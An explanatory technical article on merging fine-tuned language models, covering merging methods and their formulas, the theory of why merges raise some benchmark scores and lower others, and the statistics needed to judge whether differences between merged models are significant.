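# Why merged language models score so differently across benchmarks, and how to compare merging methods fairly

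## What merging methods do and how merged models are scored

Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned language models into one model without further training. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how a model turns input into output, and merging methods differ in the arithmetic they apply to them. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) used a method called Iso-C to merge twelve fine-tuned versions of the small model Llama 3.2 3B. The merged model gained 13.07% on PROST, a test of physical reasoning, the largest gain on any single test in the study. But its average over all sixteen tests was 2.48 points below that of Llama 3.2 3B itself.

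People merge models mainly to save compute. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that an ensemble, which runs several models and combines their answers, takes as much compute as all of them together, while running a merged model takes no more than running one of its ingredients. Merging also lets teams train different skills separately, each with its own data and training method, and combine the results afterwards. Cohere built Command A (2025) this way, and Meta averaged versions of Llama 3 that differed in their training settings. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites both as exceptions and judges that merging is still rare in mainstream development. Outside the large companies, practitioners merge models that others have published, often with an open toolkit called MergeKit. Song and Zheng note that merged models have reached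 the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Merging has also spread beyond text, and *NestedVLA* (October 2026) applies it to models that control robots.

### Base model, expert and task vector

The base model is the common starting point of all the models in a merge. An expert is any model fine-tuned from the base model and used in the merge, whatever its quality. Of the 48 public experts that Hitit and colleagues collected for four base models, only a quarter outscored their own base model on average.

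Subtracting the base model's weights from the expert's weights, position by position, gives the expert's task vector, a term from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. With θ₀ for the base model's weights and θᵢ for those of expert number i,

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

Adding τᵢ to the base model restores the expert, while subtracting it moves the model in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

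The subtraction only makes sense when the models share a base. Two networks trained from scratch may store the same function in different places, so weights at the same position may be unrelated. Even a shared base is not always enough. He et al. cite CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, both descendants of Llama 2, whose merged model performed much worse.

### The merging methods

New merging methods are still usually compared with a handful from 2022 to 2025. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (September 2026), for example, lists Task Arithmetic, TIES, DARE and TSV-Merge among its merging methods. Below, n is the number of experts and θₘ denotes the merged model's weights.

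**Weight averaging**, or model soup, takes the mean of the experts at every position:

θₘ = (θ₁ + … + θₙ) / n

*Model soups* (2022) used it in place of the usual habit of fine-tuning many times and keeping only the best run.

**Task Arithmetic** adds up the task vectors, scales the sum by a merging coefficient λ, and adds the result to the base model:

θₘ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing values on held-out validation data. With λ = 1/n, the formula reduces to weight averaging, so the two methods differ only in how far the merged model moves from the base. "Task Arithmetic" can therefore mean different calculations in different studies. Hitit and colleagues divide the sum by the number of experts and then set λ = 1, so their "Task Arithmetic" is the same calculation as a model soup. He and colleagues leave the sum undivided, try ten values of λ from 0.1 to 1,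 and count model soup as a separate method.

**TIES** is an attempt to reduce interference, the loss of performance on one task that comes from weight changes serving another. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, located two causes. Small, unimportant changes in one expert dilute an important change in another, and changes of opposite sign cancel. Their method has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the values of largest magnitude and set the rest to zero.
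2. Elect sign: at each position, add up the surviving values and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: at each position, average only the surviving values that carry the elected sign.

The merged model is then θₘ = θ₀ + λτₘ, where τₘ is the average. Yadav and colleagues found that an expert performs about as well with only the largest 20% of its changes as with all of them. Their standard recipe keeps 20% and sets λ = 1.

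Two task vectors of four numbers show how the methods part ways. Trimming here keeps the three largest values of each.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| τ₂ | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Task Arithmetic, λ = 0.5** | **0.1** | **0.2** | **−0.4** | **0.3** |
| τ₁ after trimming | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| τ₂ after trimming | −0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Elected sign | + | + | − | + |
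| **TIES, λ = 1** | **0.6** | **0.3** | **−0.4** | **0.5** |

At weight 1 the experts' changes have opposite signs. Task Arithmetic gives 0.1, which is close to no change, while TIES keeps the first expert's full 0.6 and drops the second expert's value. At weight 3 the signs agree and both methods give −0.4. In the last step, Yadav and colleagues divide by the number of experts that agree at a position, whereas the formula in Hitit and colleagues divides by the total number of experts, which would change the last row to 0.3, 0.15, −0.4 and 0.25. Hitit and colleagues also keep only the top 10% of values and set λ = 0.1, so the change they add to the base model is far smaller than under the original recipe.

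**DARE** thins out the task vectors at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each value to zero with probability p and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p):

τᵢ′ = (1 − mᵢ) ⊙ τᵢ / (1 − p)

Here mᵢ is a random string of zeros and ones, with a one wherever a value is dropped, and ⊙ means multiplication position by position. At p = 0.9, about one value in ten survives and is multiplied by ten, which keeps the expected value at each position unchanged. Yu and colleagues report that single experts still work well after losing 90% or even 99% of their changes. DARE only prepares the task vectors, so another method, often Task Arithmetic, has to add them up.

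**Localize-and-Stitch** selects rather than thins. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) looks for the small regions of each expert that hold its skill and copies only those onto the base model. In one version a short training run finds the regions, and a "dataless" version simply takes the largest values of the task vector. If mᵢ is now one inside expert i's region and zero outside it,

θₘ = θ₀ + (m₁ ⊙ τ₁ + … + mₙ ⊙ τₙ) / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

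with the division only at positions that at least one expert claims. Where regions overlap the method takes the mean, and it has no λ to tune.

**Model Stock** moves from the base model part of the way towards the average of the experts. Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, observed that fine-tuned image models perform better the closer they lie to the centre of the region that such models occupy, and they estimate that centre from as few as two models. For n experts whose task vectors stand at an average angle φ to one another, a calculation that the method repeats for each layer,

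θₘ = t · (average of the experts) + (1 − t) · θ₀, where t = n cos φ / (1 + (n − 1) cos φ)

When the task vectors of two experts are 60 degrees apart, t = 2/3. At 90 degrees, t is zero and the formula returns the base model unchanged. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually nearly at right angles, so Model Stock, which was designed for merging several versions of the same model, should change the base model very little when the experts are trained for different tasks.

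**RegMean** looks at what the weights do to data. For each linear layer it finds the weights whose outputs come closest, in squared distance, to the outputs of the experts:

W = (X₁ᵀX₁ + … + XₙᵀXₙ)⁻¹ (X₁ᵀX₁W₁ + … + XₙᵀXₙWₙ)

Wᵢ is the layer in expert i, and Xᵢ holds the inputs that reach the layer when expert i reads text from its own task. Suppose the layer has a single weight, and its typical inputs have size 3 in expert 1 and size 1 in expert 2. RegMean then averages the two weights in proportion to the squared sizes, 9 to 1, which gives 0.9W₁ + 0.1W₂. *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) presents RegMean as a way to merge models without access to the training data, but someone still has to compute the XᵀX matrices from data. He et al. used 1,000 training examples per task to compute them.

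TSV-Merge and Iso-C use **singular value decomposition**, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. The change to one weight matrix is written Δ = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and Σ contains the strengths.

TSV-Merge decomposes each expert's change separately and keeps the strongest 1/n of its patterns, so that all the experts together fill no more room than one did. The kept directions from different experts may overlap. TSV-Merge therefore replaces them with the nearest set of directions at right angles to one another, U⊥ and V⊥, and rebuilds the change for each matrix:

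θₘ = θ₀ + λ U⊥ΣV⊥ᵀ

Biases and other weights that do not form a matrix typically go through plain Task Arithmetic, as *ISO* (2026) notes.

Iso-C starts from the sum of the experts' changes and decomposes that. Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, had seen that a few strong patterns dominate the sum, which favours tasks that resemble one another and starves the rest. Iso-C gives every pattern the same strength, the mean σ̄ of all the singular values:

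θₘ = θ₀ + λσ̄UVᵀ

Strengths of 9, 2 and 1 all become 4, their average. The weakest pattern becomes four times as strong, which helps if it carries a neglected skill and hurts if it is noise. Marczak and colleagues developed the method on image classifiers, each with one clearly separate task.

### How a merged model is tested

Most tests of language models are multiple-choice. The testing software typically compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, counts the most probable option as the model's answer, and reports accuracy. Random guessing among four options scores about 25%. All sixteen tests in Hitit and colleagues are of this kind, so the merged models in that study never had to write out a solution.

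Mathematics tests commonly require the model to write out an answer. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, gives a point when the final answer exactly matches the key, so a correct answer in an unexpected format can fail. Coding tests run the model's program against prepared test cases, and pass@1 is the share of problems solved in a single attempt. IFEval uses a program to check whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit. He et al. score it per prompt, so a reply that breaks any instruction earns no point.

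Unlike on most benchmarks, a model scores well on safety tests by refusing harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A model that declined everything would reach 100%, so evaluators also test for over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 450 prompts, including questions like "how do I kill a Python process", where killing means stopping a program.

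Essays, advice and conversation have no answer key, so evaluators commonly ask a second language model to rate a reply on a scale or choose between it and another reply. The score depends on the judging model and its instructions as well as on the reply.

Tests that aim at the same property form a benchmark family. These families recur in comparisons of merging methods:

| Benchmark family | Example test | What earns the point |
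|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU | the correct option |
| Commonsense and science questions | ARC | the correct option |
| Multilingual understanding | M_MMLU | the correct option, in several languages |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | a matching final answer |
| Coding | HumanEval+ | a program that passes its tests |
| Instruction following | IFEval | a reply that obeys every instruction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | the true option |
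| Refusal of harmful requests | HarmBench | a refusal |
| Over-refusal | XSTest | an answer to a harmless prompt |

Their sizes differ enormously. In the collection that He and colleagues use, HumanEval+ has 164 problems and M_MMLU about 60,000 questions.

### Normalised performance and relative gain

An average of raw scores mixes easy tests with hard ones, so Ilharco and colleagues divided the merged model's score on each task by the score of the expert for that task. The mean of these ratios is the normalised performance. For example, if the merged model scores 72 in mathematics, where the expert scores 80, and 40 in coding, where the expert scores 50, the ratios are 0.9 and 0.8, and the normalised performance is 0.85. On eight image tasks, Ilharco and colleagues reached 98.9% on average when they merged experts in pairs, and 91.2% with the best merge of all eight. *Model Merging* (2026)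 reports up to 97% for TSV-Merge.

Such figures include what the base model could do before merging. If the base model scored 64 in mathematics, its figure would be 80% without any merging. Marczak and colleagues correct for this by dividing the merged model's improvement over the base by the expert's improvement over the base. In the example, the merged model gains 8 points and the expert gains 16, so the merged model gets 50% by this measure, compared with 90% by the other.

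Relative gain is the percentage change from the base model's score, so a rise from 50 to 51 is a relative gain of 2%. It doesn't use the experts' scores, and it suits collections of experts that have no assigned task. Percentages are easy to confuse with percentage points. Hitit and colleagues label their figures relative improvement, but the figures are consistent only as percentage points. Their largest Task Arithmetic merge of Llama 3.1 8B is 1.56 above a base score of 56.9 and 0.58 below the best expert's score of 59.0. Adding 1.56 to 56.9 and subtracting 0.58 from 59.0 both give about 58.4, while treating the figures as percentages would give two different scores for the same merge.

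Whether a merge counts as a success can depend on the measure. If the base model in the mathematics example had scored 74 instead of 64, the merged model's 72 would still be 90% of the expert's score, but its relative gain over the base model would be −2.7%.

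## Theory of why one merge raises some scores and lowers others

A merged model uses the same weights for every benchmark, but tasks differ in how much they depend on each weight. A change that barely affects answers about history may ruin the model's arithmetic. Theorists describe this with the loss, which measures how wrong a model is on a task, and its curvature, which measures how fast the loss grows as the weights move away from their best values. Curvature is high for weight changes that strongly affect a task and close to zero for those that hardly affect it. Task Arithmetic uses one merging coefficient λ for all the experts, so the same value has to work for tasks with very different curvatures.

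### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose a model has only two weights. The base model is at (0, 0), expert A at (1, 0) and expert B at (0, 1), so Task Arithmetic puts the merged model at (λ, λ). Each expert has a loss of zero on its own task. Task A has curvature 1 along its own expert's weight and only 0.25 along the other. Task B also has curvature 1 along its own expert's weight, but 4 along the other. The losses of the merged model are

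task A: ½[(1 − λ)² + 0.25λ²]

task B: ½[(1 − λ)² + 4λ²]

The first term is the increase in loss from stopping short of the task's own expert, and the second is the increase from the other expert's change. Raising λ reduces the first and increases the second. If h is the curvature along the other expert's weight, the best λ is 1/(1 + h), which is 0.8 for task A and 0.2 for task B.

| Merged model | Task A loss | Task B loss | Sum |
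|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (base model) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| λ = 0.2 (best for B) | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.725 |
| λ = 0.32 (lowest sum) | 0.244 | 0.436 | 0.68 |
| λ = 0.5 (weight averaging) | 0.156 | 0.625 | 0.781 |
| λ = 0.8 (best for A) | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 for expert A, 0.8 for expert B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The best setting for task A gives a loss of 1.30 on task B, compared with 0.50 for the base model. Merging improves task B only when λ is below 0.4, but it improves task A up to 1.6. Plain weight averaging falls between these limits, so it improves task A and harms task B, though the average of the two still improves. TIES would change nothing here, because the experts alter different weights and no signs conflict.

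The last row of the table scales the two experts separately. Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, derive a general formula that leads to this merge. With Hᵢ for the matrix of task i's curvatures, and equal importance for all tasks, the change to add to the base model is

(H₁ + … + Hₙ)⁻¹ (H₁τ₁ + … + Hₙτₙ)

RegMean has the same form, with its XᵀX matrices in place of the curvatures. In the example, the formula gives the lowest possible sum of losses, 0.50. But task A has a loss of 0.40 under this merge, compared with 0.244 when merged with the single coefficient λ = 0.32. Someone who compared the two merges on task A alone would choose the one that is worse overall.

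### What the quadratic approximation leaves out

The example assumes that the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, which is roughly true for small changes. Moayedikia (2026) measured the error of this approximation in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, using logistic regression problems with 15 parameters. These problems are small enough to compute every quantity exactly, which is not possible for a language model with billions of weights. Each merge started from one task's expert and added the other expert's task vector, multiplied by a scale. The quadratic formula's median error in predicting the increase in loss was 2.9% at a scale of 0.1, 22% at full scale and 38% at double scale. In a tenth of the cases at full scale, the error exceeded 62%.

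The example also assumes that each expert is at the lowest point of its own task's loss, so merging can only raise that loss. Real experts may not be at that point, because they may overfit their training data or stop training early. In a separate experiment with BERT, an older and much smaller language model, Moayedikia found that the merged model had a lower validation loss than the task's own expert in 73 of 240 cases.

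Many benchmarks, including most tests of general knowledge, have no expert trained for them. For these, the slope of the loss at the base model matters as well as the curvature. If the combined weight change happens to point down that slope, the score rises.

A change in loss also doesn't reliably predict a change in benchmark score. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions changes only when a different option becomes the most probable, so the loss can rise considerably before any answer changes. But if the leading options were close in probability, even a small rise can change many answers.

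### Interference

Researchers use the word "interference" loosely. *Model Merging* says the term has no established formal definition yet and applies it to any interaction between tasks that hinders merging. The paper measures interference by the overlap between the experts' singular vectors, and supports this measure by showing that merged models improve when a method reduces the overlap. This result supports the method but doesn't show whether the measure would predict the results of other methods.

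Moayedikia defines interference through the loss instead. Let d be the merged model's weights minus those of the expert for task k. In the quadratic approximation, the merged model's extra loss on that task is

½ dᵀHₖd

which expands into three parts. *Shrinkage* is the cost of using less than the full task vector of the task's own expert, and *overlap* is the cost of the other experts' changes in directions to which the task is sensitive. These are the two terms of the worked example. The third part, *alignment*, adds to the loss when the other experts' changes oppose the expert's own and λ is below 1. It is zero in the example.

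At λ = 1 the alignment part disappears, so opposite signs are not always a problem in themselves. Suppose expert A changes a weight by 0.6 and expert B changes it by −0.4. Adding both in full gives 0.2, which is 0.4 away from expert A's change. If expert B's change were +0.4, the sum would be 1.0, which is also 0.4 away. Signs do matter under averaging, which gives 0.1 when they conflict and 0.5 when they agree, so the conflicting pair ends up five times as far from expert A's change. A method that resolves sign conflicts should therefore help more in merges that resemble averaging.

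Task vectors for different tasks are usually nearly at right angles, but the experts can still interfere with one another. In the worked example, the task vectors are exactly at right angles, yet merging greatly worsens performance on task B. Moayedikia shows that task vectors at right angles can interfere strongly and overlapping ones can combine well, depending on the curvature along them.

Moayedikia also suggests that the ranking of merging methods changes from task to task because no existing method controls all three parts, so each does badly where the part it neglects is large. In this account, sign election in TIES acts on alignment and random dropping in DARE acts on overlap. The paper offers this interpretation without proof, and it fits DARE poorly. DARE preserves the expected value at each position, but at a drop rate of p = 0.9 it multiplies the expected square by ten. Overlap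 depends on squares, so in the quadratic approximation DARE should increase it.

Some conflicts do not show up in a comparison of two task vectors. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, list several for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the base model fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Two adapters that push the weights in the same direction may together move them twice as far as either would alone. One adapter may also change the internal signals that another relies on, even when their weight changes look unrelated. These are useful hypotheses, but the paper's results come from a simulator and pilot runs, and Tang and colleagues say that the results illustrate an expected ordering.

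### Linear mode connectivity

All of this presupposes that the merged model still works. Two good models can have bad ones between them, and averaging would then produce a bad one. Researchers check by computing the loss at points on the straight line between the two models:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α from 0 to 1

The models have linear mode connectivity if the loss along this line never rises much above the loss of the worse model. The height of any rise is the loss barrier. Song and Zheng measure it from the worse of the two models, while *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measures it from the average of the two. If the loss climbs evenly from 1 at one end to 2 at the other, the barrier is 0 by the first definition and 0.5 by the second. Barrier heights from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

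Models with a common base usually have low barriers. Song and Zheng give a standard bound: the loss of the average of two models exceeds the average of their losses by at most

(L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L is an upper limit on the curvature and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, which keeps the distance small. It also preserves the order of the units inside each layer, which networks trained from scratch do not share: a layer with n units can have them in n! different orders without any effect on what the network computes.

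Such differences can be undone before merging. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) rewrites the weights of both models without changing their behaviour, and learns the two rewritings together so that the models line up. The loss barrier on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was then close to zero for medium-sized language models and small for models with billions of weights.

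Long fine-tuning can weaken connectivity. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* found that barriers between LoRA experts grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference duration. The paper concludes that overtrained experts remain in the same low-loss region and that the noise each expert contributes limits the merge.

A low barrier rules out a collapse between the two models, but it does not ensure that the merged model will improve on the base for each task. The worked example has no barrier, because task B's loss only rises, from 0 to 2.5, along the line from expert B to expert A. Yet the loss at the midpoint is 0.625, which is worse than the base model's 0.50. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) likewise considers straight-line merging plausible for fine-tuned models, without any guarantee that arbitrary ones will merge safely.

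### Mergeability

Some experts retain much more of their performance after merging than others. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) defines an expert's mergeability as its average score on its own task after repeated merges with randomly chosen partners.

Their main experiment used experts that had each learned a single fact. They took 1,931 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, and gave them to Llama 3.2 3B with eight options per question. The model answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the other 824, they trained a LoRA adapter on the Wikipedia page about the entity, and 639 of the adapters corrected the answer. They then merged each successful adapter with 50 randomly chosen others using KNOTS, which expresses LoRA updates in a common set of directions before combining them. They checked whether the merged model still answered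 the question correctly, and repeated this process five or ten times per adapter.

The scores did not follow the distribution that chance alone would produce, so some facts were more durable than others. The base model had answered all of these questions wrongly, but facts survived merging better when the correct option had been closer in probability to the option it chose. Such a fact needs only a small shift in probability, and a small shift is more likely to survive when 50 other adapters are changing the same weights. The size of the weight change explained almost none of the difference in durability, with rank correlations of about 0.1.

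Rahamim and colleagues report the same pattern for whole tasks. They merged each of 81 adapters for Mistral 7B Instruct, all at least 99% accurate on their own tasks, with ten others. Scores stayed higher on tasks where the base model was already accurate. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from single facts, because the mergeability score, like normalised performance, includes what the base model can do without any adapter. Marczak and colleagues' correction would remove this effect.

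The result also depends on the merging method. With Qwen2.5 3B, another small model, the link between prior knowledge and mergeability held under KNOTS and TIES but disappeared when Rahamim and colleagues averaged the adapters. They suggest that averaging left too few facts with intermediate scores to reveal a trend. When they trained all the weights instead of adapters, the trend generally appeared with averaging too.

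Researchers disagree about whether mergeability is a property of the expert or of the combination. Rahamim and colleagues merged adapters that had perfect mergeability scores with groups of more and less mergeable partners. These adapters did about equally well whichever group they were merged with, and the paper concludes that mergeability is mainly a property of the expert itself. But they had already done well in every random merge, so the test provides little evidence about adapters with middling scores.

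Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned image models on 20 classification tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and looked for properties of a pair that correlated with a good merge. The most predictive properties differed by method, with weight averaging, TSV-Merge and DARE forming one group and Task Arithmetic and TIES another. Since weight averaging and Task Arithmetic differ only in λ, changing λ was enough to change which properties predicted success, as the worked example would lead one to expect.

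Zhou and colleagues found that pairs of experts merged better when their strongest input directions overlapped more, and this relationship was strongest for TSV-Merge. That is in tension with the theory behind TSV-Merge, which treats overlap between experts as something to remove. Perhaps overlap causes conflict but also indicates that two tasks are similar, which helps merging.

### How well theory predicts results

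Moayedikia tested whether the interference formula predicts the loss on each task by merging BERT models in five pairs, drawn from four language tasks such as judging grammar and recognising sentiment. The merges used Task Arithmetic, TIES, DARE and a method that weights each parameter by its estimated importance, at merge weights of 0.5 and 1. Three repetitions gave 240 results. Calculating the true curvature would have taken too much computation, so Moayedikia estimated it from a running average of squared gradients that the training software already keeps.

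| Results included | Formula with estimated curvature | Squared distance from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Merge weight 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Merge weight 1 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| TIES only | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The figures are rank correlations with the observed increase in loss, averaged over the three repetitions. The formula did worse than the plain distance between the merged model and the expert, even though that distance ignores curvature. Much of the formula's overall correlation came from distinguishing the two merge weights, which was easy because the average loss barely changed at 0.5 and rose by 0.70 at 1. Within either weight, the formula's correlation was not statistically significant. The estimate of curvature may be too crude, or the quadratic approximation may fail at these distances, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

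The theory also implies that experts should merge better if their training avoids directions to which other tasks are likely to be sensitive. Moayedikia added a training penalty for moving in directions where the base model's loss has high curvature. On a small logistic regression problem, the penalty reduced the merged model's loss from 0.928 to 0.923. The base model's loss was 1.234, and a model trained on both tasks together reached 0.911, so merging without the penalty had already achieved most of the possible gain. In the BERT experiment, the penalty was too weak to change the task vectors noticeably.

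Zhou and colleagues had more success with a statistical approach. They combined 28 measurements of each pair of image models into one score and tested it on pairs that included a task left out when fitting the score. The score's correlation with the actual result ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and the image model, so it explained between a fifth and a half of the variation. The most informative measurement was the distance between the two models' gradients, which indicate how to change each model to reduce its loss.

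However, they predicted normalised performance averaged over both tasks, so a merge that keeps 100% of one expert's score and 60% of the other's counts the same as one that keeps 80% of both. For language models, then, neither approach can yet predict which benchmark scores a merge will raise and which it will lower.

### Internal measures and benchmark scores

Researchers can also examine what a merged model represents internally, instead of predicting its scores from the weights. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) did this with 7B models from the Qwen2.5 family. They merged the instruction-following model with the mathematics model, and separately with the coding model, using five methods: weight averaging, Task Arithmetic, TIES, DARE followed by TIES, and SLERP, which moves between two models along an arc instead of a straight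 line.

To measure behaviour, they ran five groups of benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, covering general reasoning, hard mathematics, reasoning over long texts, graduate-level science and professional knowledge. To examine internal representations, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from the model's internal signals. If a probe can predict whether a noun is plural, for example, the model has encoded that information. They applied more than 160 probing tasks to the last layer, covering word structure (morphology), sentence structure (syntax), meaning, reasoning and discourse.

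On the benchmarks, merged models mostly scored between their two parents, and on hard mathematics they scored below even the weaker parent. But on the probing tasks they often beat both parents, especially on morphology and syntax, where nearly all the merges with the mathematics model did so. The gains from merging with the coding model were smaller.

The results were more consistent for the merging methods. SLERP and weight averaging did better than TIES and DARE-TIES on both the benchmarks and the probing tasks, though the differences were smaller on the probing tasks. Models merged with TIES or DARE-TIES often scored below both parents on the benchmarks. Sigrist and Waldis suggest that SLERP and weight averaging, the simpler methods, preserve the geometric relationships among the weights, but they did not test this explanation.

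Overall, the models' probing results correlated only weakly with their benchmark scores. The strongest correlations, those for morphology and syntax, ranged from 0.14 to 0.33 and were based on only ten merged models from one family. A weak correlation is not surprising, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses when it answers, and probing the last layer may miss changes that merging made earlier in the network. Better grammatical probing results are therefore weak evidence that a merged model will solve more mathematics problems.

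## Statistics of how large a benchmark difference must be to count

Theory cannot yet predict which scores a merge will raise, so merging methods have to be compared on measured scores. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so two equally good merged models will rarely score exactly the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar questions. A model's score then estimates the share of that supply it would answer correctly, and the standard error is the typical distance between the score and the true share.

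### The standard error of a score

Let p be the true share. On a randomly drawn question, the model scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of this score, which is its average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

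Because p is unknown, evaluators use the measured score instead. On the 164 problems in HumanEval+, a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 3.1 at 80% and 1.7 at 95%. Halving the standard error at a given score takes four times as many questions.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, a distance called its half-width. The interval contains the true share in about 95% of samples.

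When two models' errors are unrelated, the variances of their scores add up:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If both models score about 50%, the half-width for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.5/n). Two equally good models would differ by more than this in about one comparison in twenty, so researchers call a larger difference statistically significant at the 5% level. The table gives the half-width for tests common in merging studies.

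| Test | Questions | 95% half-width of an unpaired difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 164 | 10.8 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 378 | 7.1 |
| HarmBench (refusal) | 410 | 6.8 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 541 | 6.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | about 1,320 | 3.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | 2.0 |

A reader who sees only two overall HumanEval+ scores therefore can't conclude much from a ten-point lead. If both models score 80%, the half-widths shrink by a fifth, but the order of the tests stays the same.

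Averaging several tests reduces noise less than one might expect, because the smallest test contributes most of it. An equally weighted average of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ has a half-width of √(10.8² + 7.1²)/2, or about 6.5 points, compared with 7.1 for MBPP+ alone.

### Paired comparison

Evaluators normally give every merged model the same questions. A question that both models answer correctly, or both answer wrongly, adds nothing to the difference between their scores. Only the questions on which exactly one model is right matter. Let b be the number that only model A answers correctly and c the number that only model B does. The difference in scores is (b − c)/n. Question by question, the difference is +1 in b cases, −1 in c cases and 0 in the rest, which gives

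paired SE = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

When the two scores are close, the squared term is negligible. With d for the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, the formula becomes

paired SE ≈ √(d/n)

If two models each scored 50% and their successes were independent, exactly one of them would be right on half the questions. Then d = 0.5, which gives the unpaired formula. But if d is only 0.1, the half-width on IFEval is 1.96 × √(0.1/541), or about 2.7 points instead of 6.0. On HumanEval+ it falls from 10.8 to 4.8 points, and on MATH from 2.0 to 0.9.

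Pairing helps most when the models are similar. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p). For two models at 50%, this means that exactly one is right on about a quarter of the questions, and pairing narrows the interval by only about 30%. Wang expects larger reductions in controlled experiments on similar models. Merges of the same experts should be among the pairs that benefit most, because they share a base model and task vectors and so will usually get the same questions right and wrong. Two merges may differ only in λ or in how they treat small weight changes.

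*Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) includes counts of this kind for merged image classifiers. On MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, the paper's new method scored 0.36 points above TIES, which is less than the full width of the confidence interval around its own score. But of the 80 images that only one of the two models classified correctly, the new method got 58 right and TIES got 22. McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. This probability, known as the p-value, was 0.00007, so the small lead is very unlikely to be luck.

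Exactly one of these two methods was right on 12.6% of the paper's 87,432 test images. Much of that came from the 9-point gap between their scores, since d can never be smaller than that gap. The 10% in the IFEval example is therefore only an illustration. The true figure has to come from question-level results, and a reader who has only the overall scores has to use the wider unpaired interval. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' question scores.

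Miller also shows how benchmarks can seem to disagree when standard errors are ignored. In his example of two invented models, Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Dreadnought wins on two of the three benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead is significant, because the paired confidence intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero. When two merging methods swap places between a large test and a small one, the lead on the small test may likewise not be significant.

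### Repeated sampling

Pairing removes the noise from some questions being harder than others, but not the noise from randomness in a model's answers. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so the same merged model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next.

Miller separates these two kinds of noise. Let x be the model's chance of success on a question, σ² the variance between attempts at that question, and K the number of attempts. The variance of the score is

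[variance of x + (average of σ²)/K] / n

If the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, the variance of x is 1/12 and the average of σ² is 1/6. Two attempts per question then cut the variance of the benchmark score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. The standard error must be computed from each question's average over its attempts, because answers to the same question can't be counted as independent questions.

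*SimMerge* (2026), a study of language-model merging, ran each evaluation three times with different random seeds and reported the mean. Under Miller's assumptions, this reduces the standard error of a single score by about a quarter.

For a paired difference, the reduction can be much greater. Wang found that the randomness of answers usually adds more noise to a paired difference than the choice of questions does. For two typical models that each solve half of HumanEval, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points without pairing or repeated sampling. Using either method alone lowers it to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

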